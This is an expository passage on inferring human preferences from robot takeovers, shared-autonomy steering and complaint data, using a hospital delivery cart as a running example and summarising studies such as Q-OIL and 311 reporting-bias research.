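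If L is too small, the robot learns nothing about the dangerous states that the person kept it from reaching, but if L is too large, the labels become wrong. Steering left to avoid a bed may still be right half a second later, but two seconds later it could put the cart into the wall. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the robot's shortfall that includes both kinds of error. In their driving simulator, the best value of L was 4 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

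With a human supervisor in that simulator, their method completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The best competing method completed 46% and needed 4,900 steps of human control. In a version with a simulated supervisor, removing the predicted pairs cut the success rate from 81% to 42%.

The four assumptions lead to different lessons from the same event. Suppose the porter says nothing for four minutes on route B and then takes over.

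| Assumption | The four silent minutes | The moment before the takeover | The porter's steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is approval (EIL) | Good | Bad | Something to imitate |
| A takeover is a penalty (RLIF) | Reward of 0 | Reward of −1 | Useful data, but possibly poor |
| Gain against effort (MILE) | Taking over was probably not worth the effort | It was probably worth the effort | What the porter would choose |
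| A judgement on the near future (Predictive Preference Learning) | No lesson | Worse than the porter's action, now and in the next few states | Something to imitate |

### What real supervisors did

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against human behavior. Eight participants with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a highly successful policy for each task and used its value function, V*, to estimate how close each state was to success. They could then score every action, whether the robot or a person had chosen it.

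If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions would have been worse at the moments of takeover than at other times. They were about equally good. What differed was the recent past, because people typically stepped in after V* had stopped rising or begun to fall. The researchers therefore propose a model based on progress:

P(takeover) = α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

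Here k is how far back the person looks, δ is the least progress they will accept, α is the takeover rate when progress is too slow, and β is the takeover rate when it is not.

On held-out data, this model flagged 61% of the steps with an intervention, while a model based on single actions flagged 45%. But only 17.5% of this model's flags were correct, compared with 11.4% for the single-action model and 8.4% for random guessing. Progress explains interventions better than single actions do, though most of what decides the exact moment of a takeover remains unexplained.

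The instructions may also have influenced the result. Participants were told to step in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, and the study found that they stepped in when progress was insufficient. The tasks rewarded only success, so they involved no tradeoffs. In a task with tradeoffs, a porter might tolerate a slow cart for a minute but react at once when it heads for a patient.

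If the finding holds on a ward, the cart's software has to be careful about which action it penalizes. If the cart stalls outside a lift for a minute and then sets off correctly just as the porter loses patience and takes over, RLIF would assign its −1 to the correct move rather than to the delay.

The progress model has its own difficulty here because the cart's V* depends on the weights the hospital wants to learn. The designers would have to try many candidate weights and keep those that best predict the porter's takeovers.

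The corrections themselves were poor. According to the reference policy's values, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of them, where chance would give 50%. The actions people took while in control implied about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.9 times for the demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it had started. Part of the gap may come from different ways of doing a task, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Even so, these results are evidence against EIL and every other method that imitates the supervisor.

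Q-OIL, the learning method in Teegavarapu and colleagues, treats corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a small bonus to the steps under human control and keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover, where the robot was failing. The bonus loses its influence as takeovers become rare. When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL did best and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. However, Q-OIL also needs a reward for completing the task, which is unknown on a ward and which RLIF was designed to do without.

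### Making comparisons out of a single intervention

Even a clumsy correction can be better than what it replaced. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, rely on this weaker claim and treat each intervention as if the person had answered a series of pairwise comparisons. Their data are 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm in a pick-and-place task.

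For the period after the intervention, the software pairs the corrected path with the path the robot had planned. It can compare the two paths as wholes, or resample each to 30 points and compare them point by point.

Comparing pairs of moments from before the intervention requires a guess about how the person judged the robot's behaviour. One guess is that it looked steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. Another is that it seemed to improve up to a peak and then get worse. The peak can't be observed, so the software alternates between estimating its timing and fitting the value function.

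Wang and Fitzgerald tested the resulting value functions by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would step in. They measured error in the first test with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The nonlinear models were small neural networks.

| How the pairs are built | Goal error, linear | Goal error, nonlinear | Forecast error in seconds, nonlinear |
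|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, as wholes | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| The same, point by point | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| Each moment before the takeover over the next | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| A rise to a peak, then a fall | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The corrected path best predicted the goal, while the period before the takeover was most useful for predicting when the next one would come. A model that combined the best version of each predicted both well. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data, which suggests that the timing follows a pattern that people share. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the values leading up to a takeover, forecasts became worse for five of the six models in the final comparison. The order therefore mattered, which is consistent with the progress model.

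Comparing each moment only with the next generally worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. This makes sense for the cart, because if the porter takes over in the fifth minute of route B, the last few seconds were probably getting worse, but there is little reason to think the third minute was worse than the first.

### What this means for readable weights

The error of the linear model, a weighted sum, was more than 20 times the neural network's with point-by-point pairs and 13 times with pairs from before the takeover. This is a drawback for anyone who wants weights that people can read, because a neural network has no single weight for minutes per near pass.

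The weighted sum is still worth considering. Wang and Fitzgerald's features describe motion, such as how directly the arm is heading for the goal and how far away it is. People probably care about these in combination. A detour hardly matters at the start but looks like a mistake near the end, and a weighted sum of the raw features cannot express that. The cart's features are closer to things people mind in themselves. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained every model to assign high probability to the true goal, which they knew, so the networks did not get their accuracy from corrections alone. Their test also involved finding a goal rather than trading one good against another.

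Still, the result is a warning that a weighted sum can fit badly without anybody noticing. Suppose the first near pass of a run is as bad as 4 minutes, but the second is as bad as 8 because it makes people feel that the cart is out of control. Then no single weight is right for both near passes. As with night and day passes, the remedy is to add a feature, in this case the number of near passes after the first. To check for such problems, the hospital could fit a weighted sum and a neural network to the same takeovers and compare how well they predict new ones. If the network predicts much better, the list of features needs revising.

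It would also be sensible to model how bad a run is separately from when a porter takes over. The weights should describe how bad the run is, and they can stay linear and readable. The timing of a takeover also depends on effort, attention and recent progress. A more flexible model can predict that timing, because the cart doesn't use that model to plan its routes.

### Late interventions

Supervisors who take over too late teach the wrong behavior. If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. With the same amount of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

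Their remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale of four grades:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state.
4. It had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it.

The grade represents how much cost the supervisor let build up before acting. The method compares a stretch of behaviour that led to an intervention with one that did not, and infers that the first was worse only if its grade was at least as high as the second's. For the cart, suppose an attentive porter (grade 1) lets route A pass, while a distracted one (grade 3) takes over on route B. B's cost exceeded a high limit and A's stayed under a low one, so B is worse and w > 3. If the distracted porter had let A pass and the attentive one had taken over on B,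 the comparison would not show which route was worse. This is the argument from the start of the section, except that it uses a rough measure of T instead of assuming that T never changes.

The study also includes one of the few direct tests against learning from comparisons. Human experts supervised a car in a driving simulator. For a rival method, they also answered at least as many comparisons as they had made interventions. Every method in the table could also learn from the experts' driving.

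| Method | Runs ending in a crash or off the road, highway | The same, roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions with delay grades | 34% | 24% |
| Comparisons | 83% | 32% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% |
| EIL | 100% | 30% |

The advantage over comparisons was large on the highway, moderate at the roundabout and small at an intersection, where the rates were 40% and 46%. The experts had also intervened most on the highway, more than 2,200 times. When cruder labels based on a preset target replaced the experts' own grades, the highway figure rose to 58%, so much of the benefit came from asking people how late they had been. The method therefore combines unprompted feedback with a short questionnaire. A porter could probably answer one question per takeover at the end of a shift.

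EIL counts the absence of an intervention as approval, so when the supervisor was slow to react, it learned that the seconds in which the car was drifting towards a crash were fine. Its car was the fastest on the highway and failed on every run.

### How a robot's record changes what people correct

Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as a robot improves, because people come to trust it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expected the same but found the opposite.

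Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements. Without intervention, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of them and the incompetent version in 25%. The arm's motion was also varied to be direct, legible (exaggerated so that its target was obvious early), or misleading about its target.

| Measure | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
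| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of the path left at the correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Share of the path left at the correction, direct motion | 14% | 5% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier and more often than necessary, but held off correcting the incompetent one until it had almost finished. Wang and colleagues suggest that a good record raises expectations, so any small deviation looks like a fault. Legibility had no significant effect on how many failures people missed or how many successes they corrected, though ten people per condition may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

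This supports Jeon and colleagues' idea that tolerance depends on what people expect, but it complicates pairing silences with takeovers. Suppose the cart is clumsy in its first week, so the porter tolerates a cost of up to 15.5 minutes and doesn't intervene on route B, which costs 15. By the tenth week the cart has improved, the porter's tolerance has dropped to 13.5, and he takes over on route A, which costs 14. If the designers treated the tolerance as fixed, they would infer that B costs less than A, so 7 + 2w < 10 + w and w < 3, which is false because w is 4. They should pair only runs that are close together in time, and start afresh after each major software change.

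### When silence is approval

How strongly silence indicates good or bad behaviour depends on how often a person stays silent after each. Robert Loftin and colleagues distinguish between trainers who mostly punish and trainers who mostly reward. If a trainer who mostly punishes stays silent after 90% of good runs and 30% of bad ones, silence triples the odds that the run was good. If a trainer who mostly rewards stays silent after 30% of good runs and 90% of bad ones, silence cuts those odds to a third.

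Hardly anybody praises a delivery cart, so porters are mostly of the first kind and their silence leans towards approval. If the porter has gone to answer a phone, silence is equally likely after good and bad runs and means nothing, so the cart should record whether anybody was watching. (Visitors and patients, who have no remote control and may not know whom to tell, raise further problems; see "Correcting for who complains and what they can see".)

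Fatigue has a similar but milder effect. If a tired porter is silent after 60% of bad runs instead of 30%, the factor of three falls to 1.5. There is little evidence on how fast this happens. In the study of competent and incompetent robots, people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, so they seem to have been learning what to look for rather than getting tired, but 64 placements are much less work than a porter's shift.

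The reliability of silence also depends on the robot's error rate. The incompetent robot would have failed in 48 of its 64 placements. People let about 5 of those failures pass, along with nearly all of the 16 successes, so about a quarter of the placements they left alone were failures. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% and 7.1%, and they advise designers to trust silence less when a robot is highly competent. Those two figures do not fit the other rates in their study, which support the opposite conclusion, that silence is least reliable early on, while the cart still makes many mistakes.

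A hospital can measure how attentive its porters are by staging harmless errors. When the cart takes route C instead of A, a porter may fail to react because they didn't notice or because saving two minutes isn't worth the effort. The hospital can distinguish these explanations by sending the cart on a route five minutes longer than A, with the same single near pass. With an effort term of 2, an attentive porter should take control 99.9% of the time. If the porter doesn't intervene on a fifth of these detours, then about a fifth of their silences on other routes may also come from inattention. That rate might not apply to near passes, which are harder to ignore than a slow route, and staging those would frighten patients.

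## Learning from a user's steering in shared autonomy

A porter who takes over the cart has full control, so the software knows who caused each movement. In shared autonomy this is harder to tell, because the software combines a person's commands with the robot's own plan moment by moment. Engineers use it for surgical robots, cars and robot arms that people with limited mobility steer by joystick. A common way to combine the two is a weighted mix:

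executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) vary α with the situation, for example with the distance to the goal. The person has full control at α = 0, and the robot does at α = 1.

Suppose the porter steers the cart with a joystick, where −1 is fully left and +1 is fully right, and α is 0.6. At a junction, route A (10 minutes, 1 near pass) goes left and route B (7 minutes, 2 near passes) goes right. In both of these runs the cart turns right, onto B:

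| What the porter wants | Porter's command | Cart's command | Executed command | Bound on the near-pass weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, against the cart's choice | −1 | +1 | +0.2 | w > 3 |
| Route B, before the cart has made a choice | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | w < 3 |

The cart moves the same way both times, but the porters' intentions imply opposite bounds on w. If the software treats the route taken as the porter's choice, it infers w < 3 both times, although the true weight is 4. The porter who wanted A was already pushing the joystick fully left. With the cart's command fully right, the result is 2α − 1, so the cart turns right whenever α is above 0.5, and its path shows no sign of the porter's objection.

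Comparison-based RLHF doesn't have this problem, because the person alone gives the answer that the software records. In shared autonomy, the robot supplies part of the answer.

Recording both commands would distinguish these two runs, but people also adapt to the assistance. Suppose the cart is heading straight down a corridor (command 0) and the porter pushes the joystick fully left, which gives −0.4. A new porter may want −1 and be getting less than half of it. An experienced porter may want exactly −0.4 and push 2.5 times as hard because they know the software weakens their commands. Someone else may have stopped resisting at the junction, because the cart always turns right there anyway, and now steers right too, which looks like agreement.

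### Inferring where the user is going

To help at all, the robot needs a guess about what the person is trying to do. Dragan and Srinivasa's method compares the steering so far with the cheapest way of reaching each possible goal:

P(goal) ∝ prior probability × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest way to finish − cheapest route from the start])

The bracket is the extra cost of the person's steering if that goal is the right one. Suppose the porter has steered for four minutes. The surgical ward is now three minutes away and was six minutes away at the start, so the extra cost is 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. The maternity ward is still eight minutes away, so the extra cost is 4 + 8 − 8 = 4. If both wards were equally likely beforehand, the surgical ward now has a probability of 95%.

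This identifies a destination, not how many minutes a near pass is worth. But Dragan and Srinivasa also suggested modelling the user's cost as a weighted sum of features and updating the weights after each trajectory. They had noticed that some users steered straight to the goal while others moved along one axis at a time, and that some went over obstacles while others went around. Such weights would mix preferences with steering habits, since someone who moves along one axis at a time probably just finds the controls easier that way.

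They also warned that strong assistance towards the wrong goal corrupts the training data, because the trajectory then includes the user's reaction against the robot. They suggest, among other remedies, discarding examples in which the prediction failed. This suits goal prediction, but it would remove many of the objections a hospital could learn its weights from. When the prediction fails, the hospital should discard the executed path but keep the porter's own commands.

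*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, reports a user study from the same year in which eight students steered a robot with their arm movements to grasp the farther of two objects. The study compared a timid mode, which never took full control, with an aggressive mode, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. In half of the tasks, the robot initially headed for the wrong object. Those tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average, and the timid mode performed significantly better on them. All eight students preferred the aggressive mode when the task was hard and the robot was right. On easy tasks, some were willing to take slightly longer to stay in control.

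The students' comments matter for anyone who wants a robot to learn weights or goals from its users, although this robot learned neither. After seeing the robot make a mistake, the students no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. A porter may therefore resist the cart on a route they would have chosen, because they don't know where it is going. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, discuss this loop between the robot's predictions and the user's behaviour as a challenge for the field.

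Other systems choose the action with the lowest average cost over all the possible goals, rather than committing to one. They plan as if the true goal will become known at the next moment. If both wards are beyond the same lift, the cart can help the porter reach the lift before it's clear which ward they want. But the average leaves out any goal that isn't on the system's list.

### When no known goal fits

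Suppose the porter is steering towards the chapel, which is not on the cart's list. The extra cost is now 6 for the surgical ward and 12 for the maternity ward. Neither ward explains the steering well, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1, so the cart gives the surgical ward 99.8% and pulls towards it.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, avoid this by measuring how well each goal explains the steering by itself. They adapt the confidence measure that Bobu and colleagues had developed for physical corrections:

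confidence = (time steps × components of the command) / (2 × extra cost)

The version in their experiments also adds a constant to the extra cost. The person's share of control is 1 divided by the confidence in the most likely goal, capped at 1. With four time steps and two components, speed and direction, the confidence is 4 when the extra cost is 1, so the porter has a quarter of the control. On the way to the chapel, the confidence is only 0.67, so the porter has full control.

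Eleven people, most with a technical background, tested the method by steering a simulated robot arm from a keyboard. The tasks were to reach a goal the robot knew, to reach one it did not, and to pour from a cup at an unknown place. The baselines were no assistance and ordinary blending based on distance to the predicted goal. With the known goal, the method did about as well as ordinary blending, and both beat no assistance. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the method led to significantly less effort and error than ordinary blending and was about equal to no assistance.

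Participants then demonstrated each unfamiliar task five times, and the robot learned a new cost function from these demonstrations alone. It had used their earlier resistance only to detect that something was missing. After learning from the demonstrations, the robot reduced participants' effort on both tasks compared with no assistance.

In the pouring task, ordinary blending scored best on a measure of efficiency based on the arm's speed. Zurek and colleagues suggest that it did so by forcing users towards the wrong goal, which kept them from pouring. Evaluating shared autonomy by its motion may therefore be misleading. A hospital that judged its cart this way could count a trip as a success even though the cart had overruled the porter.

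The method is also better at detecting a missing destination than a wrong weight. Suppose the cart knows the right ward but has a near-pass weight of 1. It then calculates a cost of 11 for route A and 9 for route B, so steering along A has an extra cost of only 2. After ten time steps the confidence would be 5, and the porter's share of control would fall to 20%, even though the porter's objection is correct.

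But the same calculation could be used to learn the weight. Each goal in this method is a cost function, so the designers could list the ward several times, each with a different near-pass weight. If the porter steers along A without assistance, the extra cost is 2 for a weight of 1, 1 for a weight of 2, and zero for weights of 4 and 6. Like the nurse's push from B to A, the steering makes the low weights less likely but can't distinguish 4 from 6.

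### Corrections on top of the robot's plan

Much of the ambiguity comes from asking the person to steer all the time. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, let the robot do the task by itself and add the person's input to its plan:

executed state = planned state + person's correction

The person can correct whichever variables matter for the task, such as position, force or speed. When they leave the control device in its resting position, they make no correction. A correction shows directly how the person wants the motion to differ from the plan, so there is no share α to remove first.

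Six people tried this on three tasks from aircraft manufacturing: inserting rivets, polishing an engine cover and rolling a sheet of vinyl onto a curved surface. The researchers had built errors into the robot's plan, for example by misaligning two of the rivets by 3 millimetres. They compared this approach with doing the work by hand and with a form of shared control in which the person steered the tool's position while the robot set its angle. The table gives the average time of human input in seconds, with the total duration in brackets.

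| Task | By hand | Person steers position | Person only corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivets | 7.9 (8.5) | 34.9 (64.0) | 9.8 (44.3) |
| Polishing | 7.7 (7.7) | 21.5 (24.1) | 6.3 (12.3) |
| Vinyl | 45.9 (47.2) | 46.5 (82.7) | 14.7 (118.6) |

Corrections took much less input than continuous steering. The vinyl task took longest overall, partly because the researchers slowed the robot to give people time to spot problems. With six participants, they reported only descriptive statistics.

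The robot changed its motion and learned nothing for the next run. Li and colleagues likewise note that shared control in general lets people correct a robot temporarily without changing its long-term behaviour. Hagenow and colleagues assume that users make corrections according to an internal cost function, and they suggest adding learning later. Their data would be a good starting point for the cart, because each correction could go straight into the online update. But their participants were fixing obvious faults, whereas a porter who gives up three minutes to avoid a near pass is making a tradeoff.

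The designers also decide what people can correct. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, a 2021 follow-up, describes a method that chooses the variables automatically from the differences between expert demonstrations. If every expert passed hospital beds at the same distance, the method might offer no control over distance. Patients could still want the cart further away, and a lack of corrections would not show that they were content.

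### Objecting by voice or by changing the settings

Speech gives people a way to object that is separate from the joystick. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a user tells a robot arm what to do and then guides it with a two-axis joystick. A remark such as "tilt down a little bit" makes the same joystick push tilt the gripper instead. Once the robot has dealt with the problem, the user presses a button to cancel the correction.

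Twelve university students each did three tasks from a set of five, such as watering a plant or putting a book on a shelf. One baseline robot followed the initial instruction by itself, and the other had the same kind of joystick control without spoken corrections. The new system had the highest success rate at every stage, and its advantage was significant for grasping, moving the object and finishing the task. Participants also rated it significantly higher on six of seven measures.

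The remarks changed the controls for the current task, so the system learned no weights or goals from these users. A record of the remarks would be more useful to a hospital, because it would show when each problem started, from the remark, and when it ended, from the button press. Not every remark is an objection, though. Some participants used speech as ordinary steering, doing most of the task with spoken corrections that moved the arm along one axis at a time.

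People may also object to the amount of help. *User-customizable Shared Control* (2024) lets operators see and edit the settings that determine how much the robot assists, using a virtual-reality interface. The test task was a buzz-wire game played with a robot arm. If a porter turned the cart's assistance down, that would show that they wanted more control, but the software should not change the near-pass weight for that reason alone, because the porter may agree with the route and dislike the way the cart jerks the joystick.

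A rating at the end of the run is another separate signal. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 system by Reddy and colleagues that asked users after each shared task whether the task had succeeded. Such an answer would reveal that a porter had been overruled all the way down route B, but not where the trouble began.

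### Takeovers and recent systems

The studies above are several years old, and robots have since become more capable. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, covers 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024, along with newer work on generative models. In some of the newer systems, a person sketches a path or nudges the robot to influence which of many learned movements it makes. The underlying model doesn't change, so this input too corrects only the current motion.

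The review mentions other systems that retain something from corrections. One turns spoken corrections into lasting knowledge to reduce later interventions. In another, people correct the robot's objective instead of its current behaviour, which comes closest to learning tradeoff weights.

The review also describes many systems that hand control back to a person. Some semi-autonomous cars do this based on how confident the software is about the driver's intended path. Some surgical systems hand over a whole step, such as suturing, even though the surgeon's help is needed only occasionally. While the person has full control, the system does not blend its own commands with their steering. But a driver who takes the wheel because the car asked is not objecting to anything, so a learner that counts every takeover as a penalty would learn the wrong thing. Only takeovers that the driver starts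 could be negative feedback, and even those may have other causes, such as wanting to park somewhere else.

There is still little evidence about people. Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and among the studies with more than two, the median was ten. Most experiments lasted less than an hour. Hagenow and colleagues point out that over months people may change their habits to suit the robot. If it makes good coffee and bad tea, they may drink more coffee. Porters might stop using the cart for wards where it handles badly, and the objections from those wards would disappear from the data.

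### What the cart should log

To separate steering from objections, the hospital needs more than the cart's path:

| Record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| The porter's command and the cart's command, before blending | An overruled objection from agreement |
| The value of α, and any change made by a collision-avoidance system | A weak command from one that the software weakened |
| The predicted destination and the confidence in it | A wrong destination from a wrong tradeoff |
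| Who started each takeover, and whether the software had asked for it | An objection from a routine handover |
| Remarks, button presses and changes to the assistance settings, with their times | Dislike of the route from dislike of the assistance |
| The porter's experience with this version of the software | A new preference from adaptation |

These records would still not separate the two porters who pushed fully left in the corridor, one wanting −1 and the other −0.4. The hospital has to vary the assistance to tell them apart. It could set α to zero on a few randomly chosen runs, tell the porter beforehand and leave the collision stop active. The porter who wants −1 will still push fully left, while the one who was compensating for the software will ease off to about −0.4 after a little practice.

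The unassisted runs also give the cleanest evidence about the near-pass weight. If a porter who knows both routes steers onto A at the junction, the software can infer w > 3. It can then search the same porter's assisted runs for times when the porter pushed left while the cart turned right, and count the objections that the blending hid.

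## Correcting for who complains and what they can see

When a porter at the joystick objects to the cart's route, the commands leave a record. Patients, visitors and nurses have no joystick, so the hospital learns of their grievances only if they report them. Complaints therefore reflect two things at once:

complaints per delivery = share of deliveries that are bad × reporting rate

A bad delivery is one that leaves somebody with a grievance, and the reporting rate is the probability that this person reports it. Suppose the hospital receives 20 complaints per 1,000 deliveries, a complaint rate of 0.02. It could be that 10% of deliveries were bad and people reported 1 in 5 of them, or that 40% were bad and people reported 1 in 20. With data from more deliveries, we could estimate the complaint rate more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

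Noise complaints about East Hampton's airport in New York State fell by 48%, from 34,658 in 2022 to 18,169 in 2025, although the number of flights rose. The drop is consistent both with the East Hampton Star's suggestion that new helicopter routes may be part of the reason and with a resident's view, reported by Newsday, that many people "have given up".

The ambiguity also affects the near-pass weight, w. The rate of complaints per near pass equals the chance that a near pass upsets somebody times the chance that they report it, so a low rate may mean that patients hardly mind or that they rarely report it.

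### How unequal reporting distorts the weights

Suppose nurses object only to delay and patients only to near passes. In one month, the cart causes 400 minutes of delay and 100 near passes, and each group has 100 grievances. If grievances rise in proportion to harm, four minutes of delay cause as many grievances as one near pass, so the near-pass weight is 4.

But the nurses report 1 grievance in 5 and the patients 1 in 50. The hospital receives 20 complaints about delay and 2 about near passes, or 0.05 per minute of delay and 0.02 per near pass. Software that doesn't correct for the different reporting rates sets w to 0.4. Route B (7 minutes, 2 near passes) then appears better than route A (10 minutes, 1 near pass), with a weighted total of 7.8 instead of 10.4. The cart takes B, so patients get more near passes because they complained less.

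The standard remedy is inverse weighting, which divides each group's complaints by its reporting rate:

| | Nurses, about delay | Patients, about near passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| Complaints received | 20 | 2 |
| Complaints ÷ reporting rate | 100 | 100 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 22 | 71 |

This restores the weight of 4. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the hospital doesn't need to know both reporting rates, only that nurses are ten times as likely as patients to report a grievance.

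The correction removes the bias but makes the estimates much noisier. If complaints arrive independently, their number typically varies by about its square root, and dividing by a small reporting rate magnifies this variation. The standard error is √20 ÷ 0.2, or about 22, for nurses and √2 ÷ 0.02, or about 71, for patients. In 41% of months, the hospital would receive at most one complaint from patients. Even with a perfect estimate for the nurses, the corrected weight would then be 2 or less, and the cart would still take route B. After a year of complaints, the standard error for patients would fall to about 20% of the estimate.

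More data does not correct a wrong assumption about the reporting rate. If the hospital believes that patients report 1 grievance in 25, it will estimate 50 grievances a month and a weight of 2, however long it collects complaints. Inverse weighting also assumes that the patients who report are like those who don't. If only patients whom the cart almost knocked over complain, the correction treats 49 milder scares as equally serious for each complaint, which makes near passes look worse than they are.

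### How cities estimate reporting rates

More than a hundred North American cities have a 311 service, which residents can contact about potholes, fallen trees or cold flats. Researchers who study these services need to know whether a neighbourhood with few complaints has few problems or few people who report them. They can't tell from the complaint totals alone, so they also use other information.

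Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use repeat reports of the same incident. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the incident exists. From then on, the number of further reports depends only on how readily people report it:

reporting rate per day = repeat reports ÷ days between the first report and the end of the count

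The count of repeat reports ends when the city inspects the tree, or after a fixed period if that comes sooner. The average delay before somebody reports an incident is 1 divided by the reporting rate. Liu and colleagues prove that researchers cannot separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting without the repeat reports.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020 and to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. In New York, the estimated delay for a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to notice, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even for similar incidents. In New York, richer, whiter and better-educated areas tended to report faster.

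A simple count would have hidden this pattern, because areas that reported faster had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree. The delays in days are less reliable than the comparisons between places. To fit the data, the model had to treat about two thirds of incidents as ones that would receive no repeat reports during the count, and the delay calculation ignores this.

The method could work for a cart that breaks down in a corridor, where many people can see it. Suppose breakdowns on one ward last a total of 200 minutes after the first report and bring in 8 further reports. That is 0.04 reports per minute, so the chance that someone reports a 30-minute breakdown is 1 − exp(−0.04 × 30), or 70%. On another ward with 2 further reports in the same total time, it is 26%. But Liu and colleagues assume that people report independently, and nurses on one ward will tell each other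 that somebody has already called. The method also can't be used for near passes, which are over in a second and usually have one victim, so nobody sends a second report.

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, studied a problem that is harder to see from outside. They analysed 1,636,248 complaints about heating and hot water in New York between 2010 and 2018. Their first method assumes that a building's physical traits, such as its age and depth, affect whether the heating fails, while the neighbourhood's social traits affect whether a household calls. If each household calls with probability p when there is a problem, the chance that the city hears from a building with u flats is

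P(at least one call) = 1 − (1 − p)^u

The software alternates between estimating which silent buildings had a problem and refitting the effects of the two sets of traits. In the fitted model, each flat in an average neighbourhood has about an 8% chance of calling if there is a problem. The city therefore hears about a problem 15% of the time in a building with two flats and 80% of the time in one with 20.

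Their second method looks only at buildings from which somebody called. It compares calls per flat per day among buildings of similar size whose problems lasted about equally long. Both methods associate lower reporting with areas that have more elderly people, more households with children and more speakers of Asian languages who have limited English. In one part of Staten Island, the only residential buildings were three blocks for elderly people, with 265 flats in total, and the residents made 12 calls in the whole period.

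These associations are statistically clear but small in the second method, where a typical difference between neighbourhoods in any one trait moves a building by at most about 1.5 percentile points. The first method depends heavily on how it divides traits. It estimated less reporting where rents were higher, but Boxer and colleagues suspect that landlords there fix the heating sooner. If so, rent affects the problem itself, which the model does not allow.

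A hospital could copy this approach by using the cart's distance and speed to predict grievances and the type of ward to predict reporting. Suppose frail patients are twice as likely as others to mind a near pass but a tenth as likely to report it when they do. They will send a fifth as many complaints per near pass, and the model will attribute the whole difference to reporting. After inverse weighting, they will appear to mind near passes no more than anyone else.

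Inspections avoid some of this guesswork. *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021) uses condition scores from 0 to 100 for 29,884 stretches of street in Kansas City and 21,046 responses to a resident survey. It calculates how many complaints each neighbourhood should produce given the state of its streets, their length and the number of properties. Dividing the actual number of complaints by this expected number gives a relative reporting rate.

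Neighbourhoods that reported less than expected had worse streets, with an average score of 48 in the paper's text and 43 in one of its tables, against 68 elsewhere. Their residents reported less despite being less satisfied with street maintenance, which they rated 2.15 out of 5, against 2.91 elsewhere. Their median income was less than half as high.

Kontokosta and Hong then applied inverse weighting by multiplying each neighbourhood's pothole complaints by the ratio of its expected to actual street complaints. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 of about 1,665 pothole repairs based on complaints alone, 626 with the correction, and 543 based on street scores alone. The correction clearly shifts repairs in the right direction, but it may shift too many.

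It also assumes that people everywhere would complain equally about the same street. Residents of the under-reporting neighbourhoods mostly used the service for more serious problems, such as dangerous buildings. Patients may likewise save their complaints for pain relief or food. That would not mean they mind near passes less than delay, so the hospital should compare complaints about the cart only with each other.

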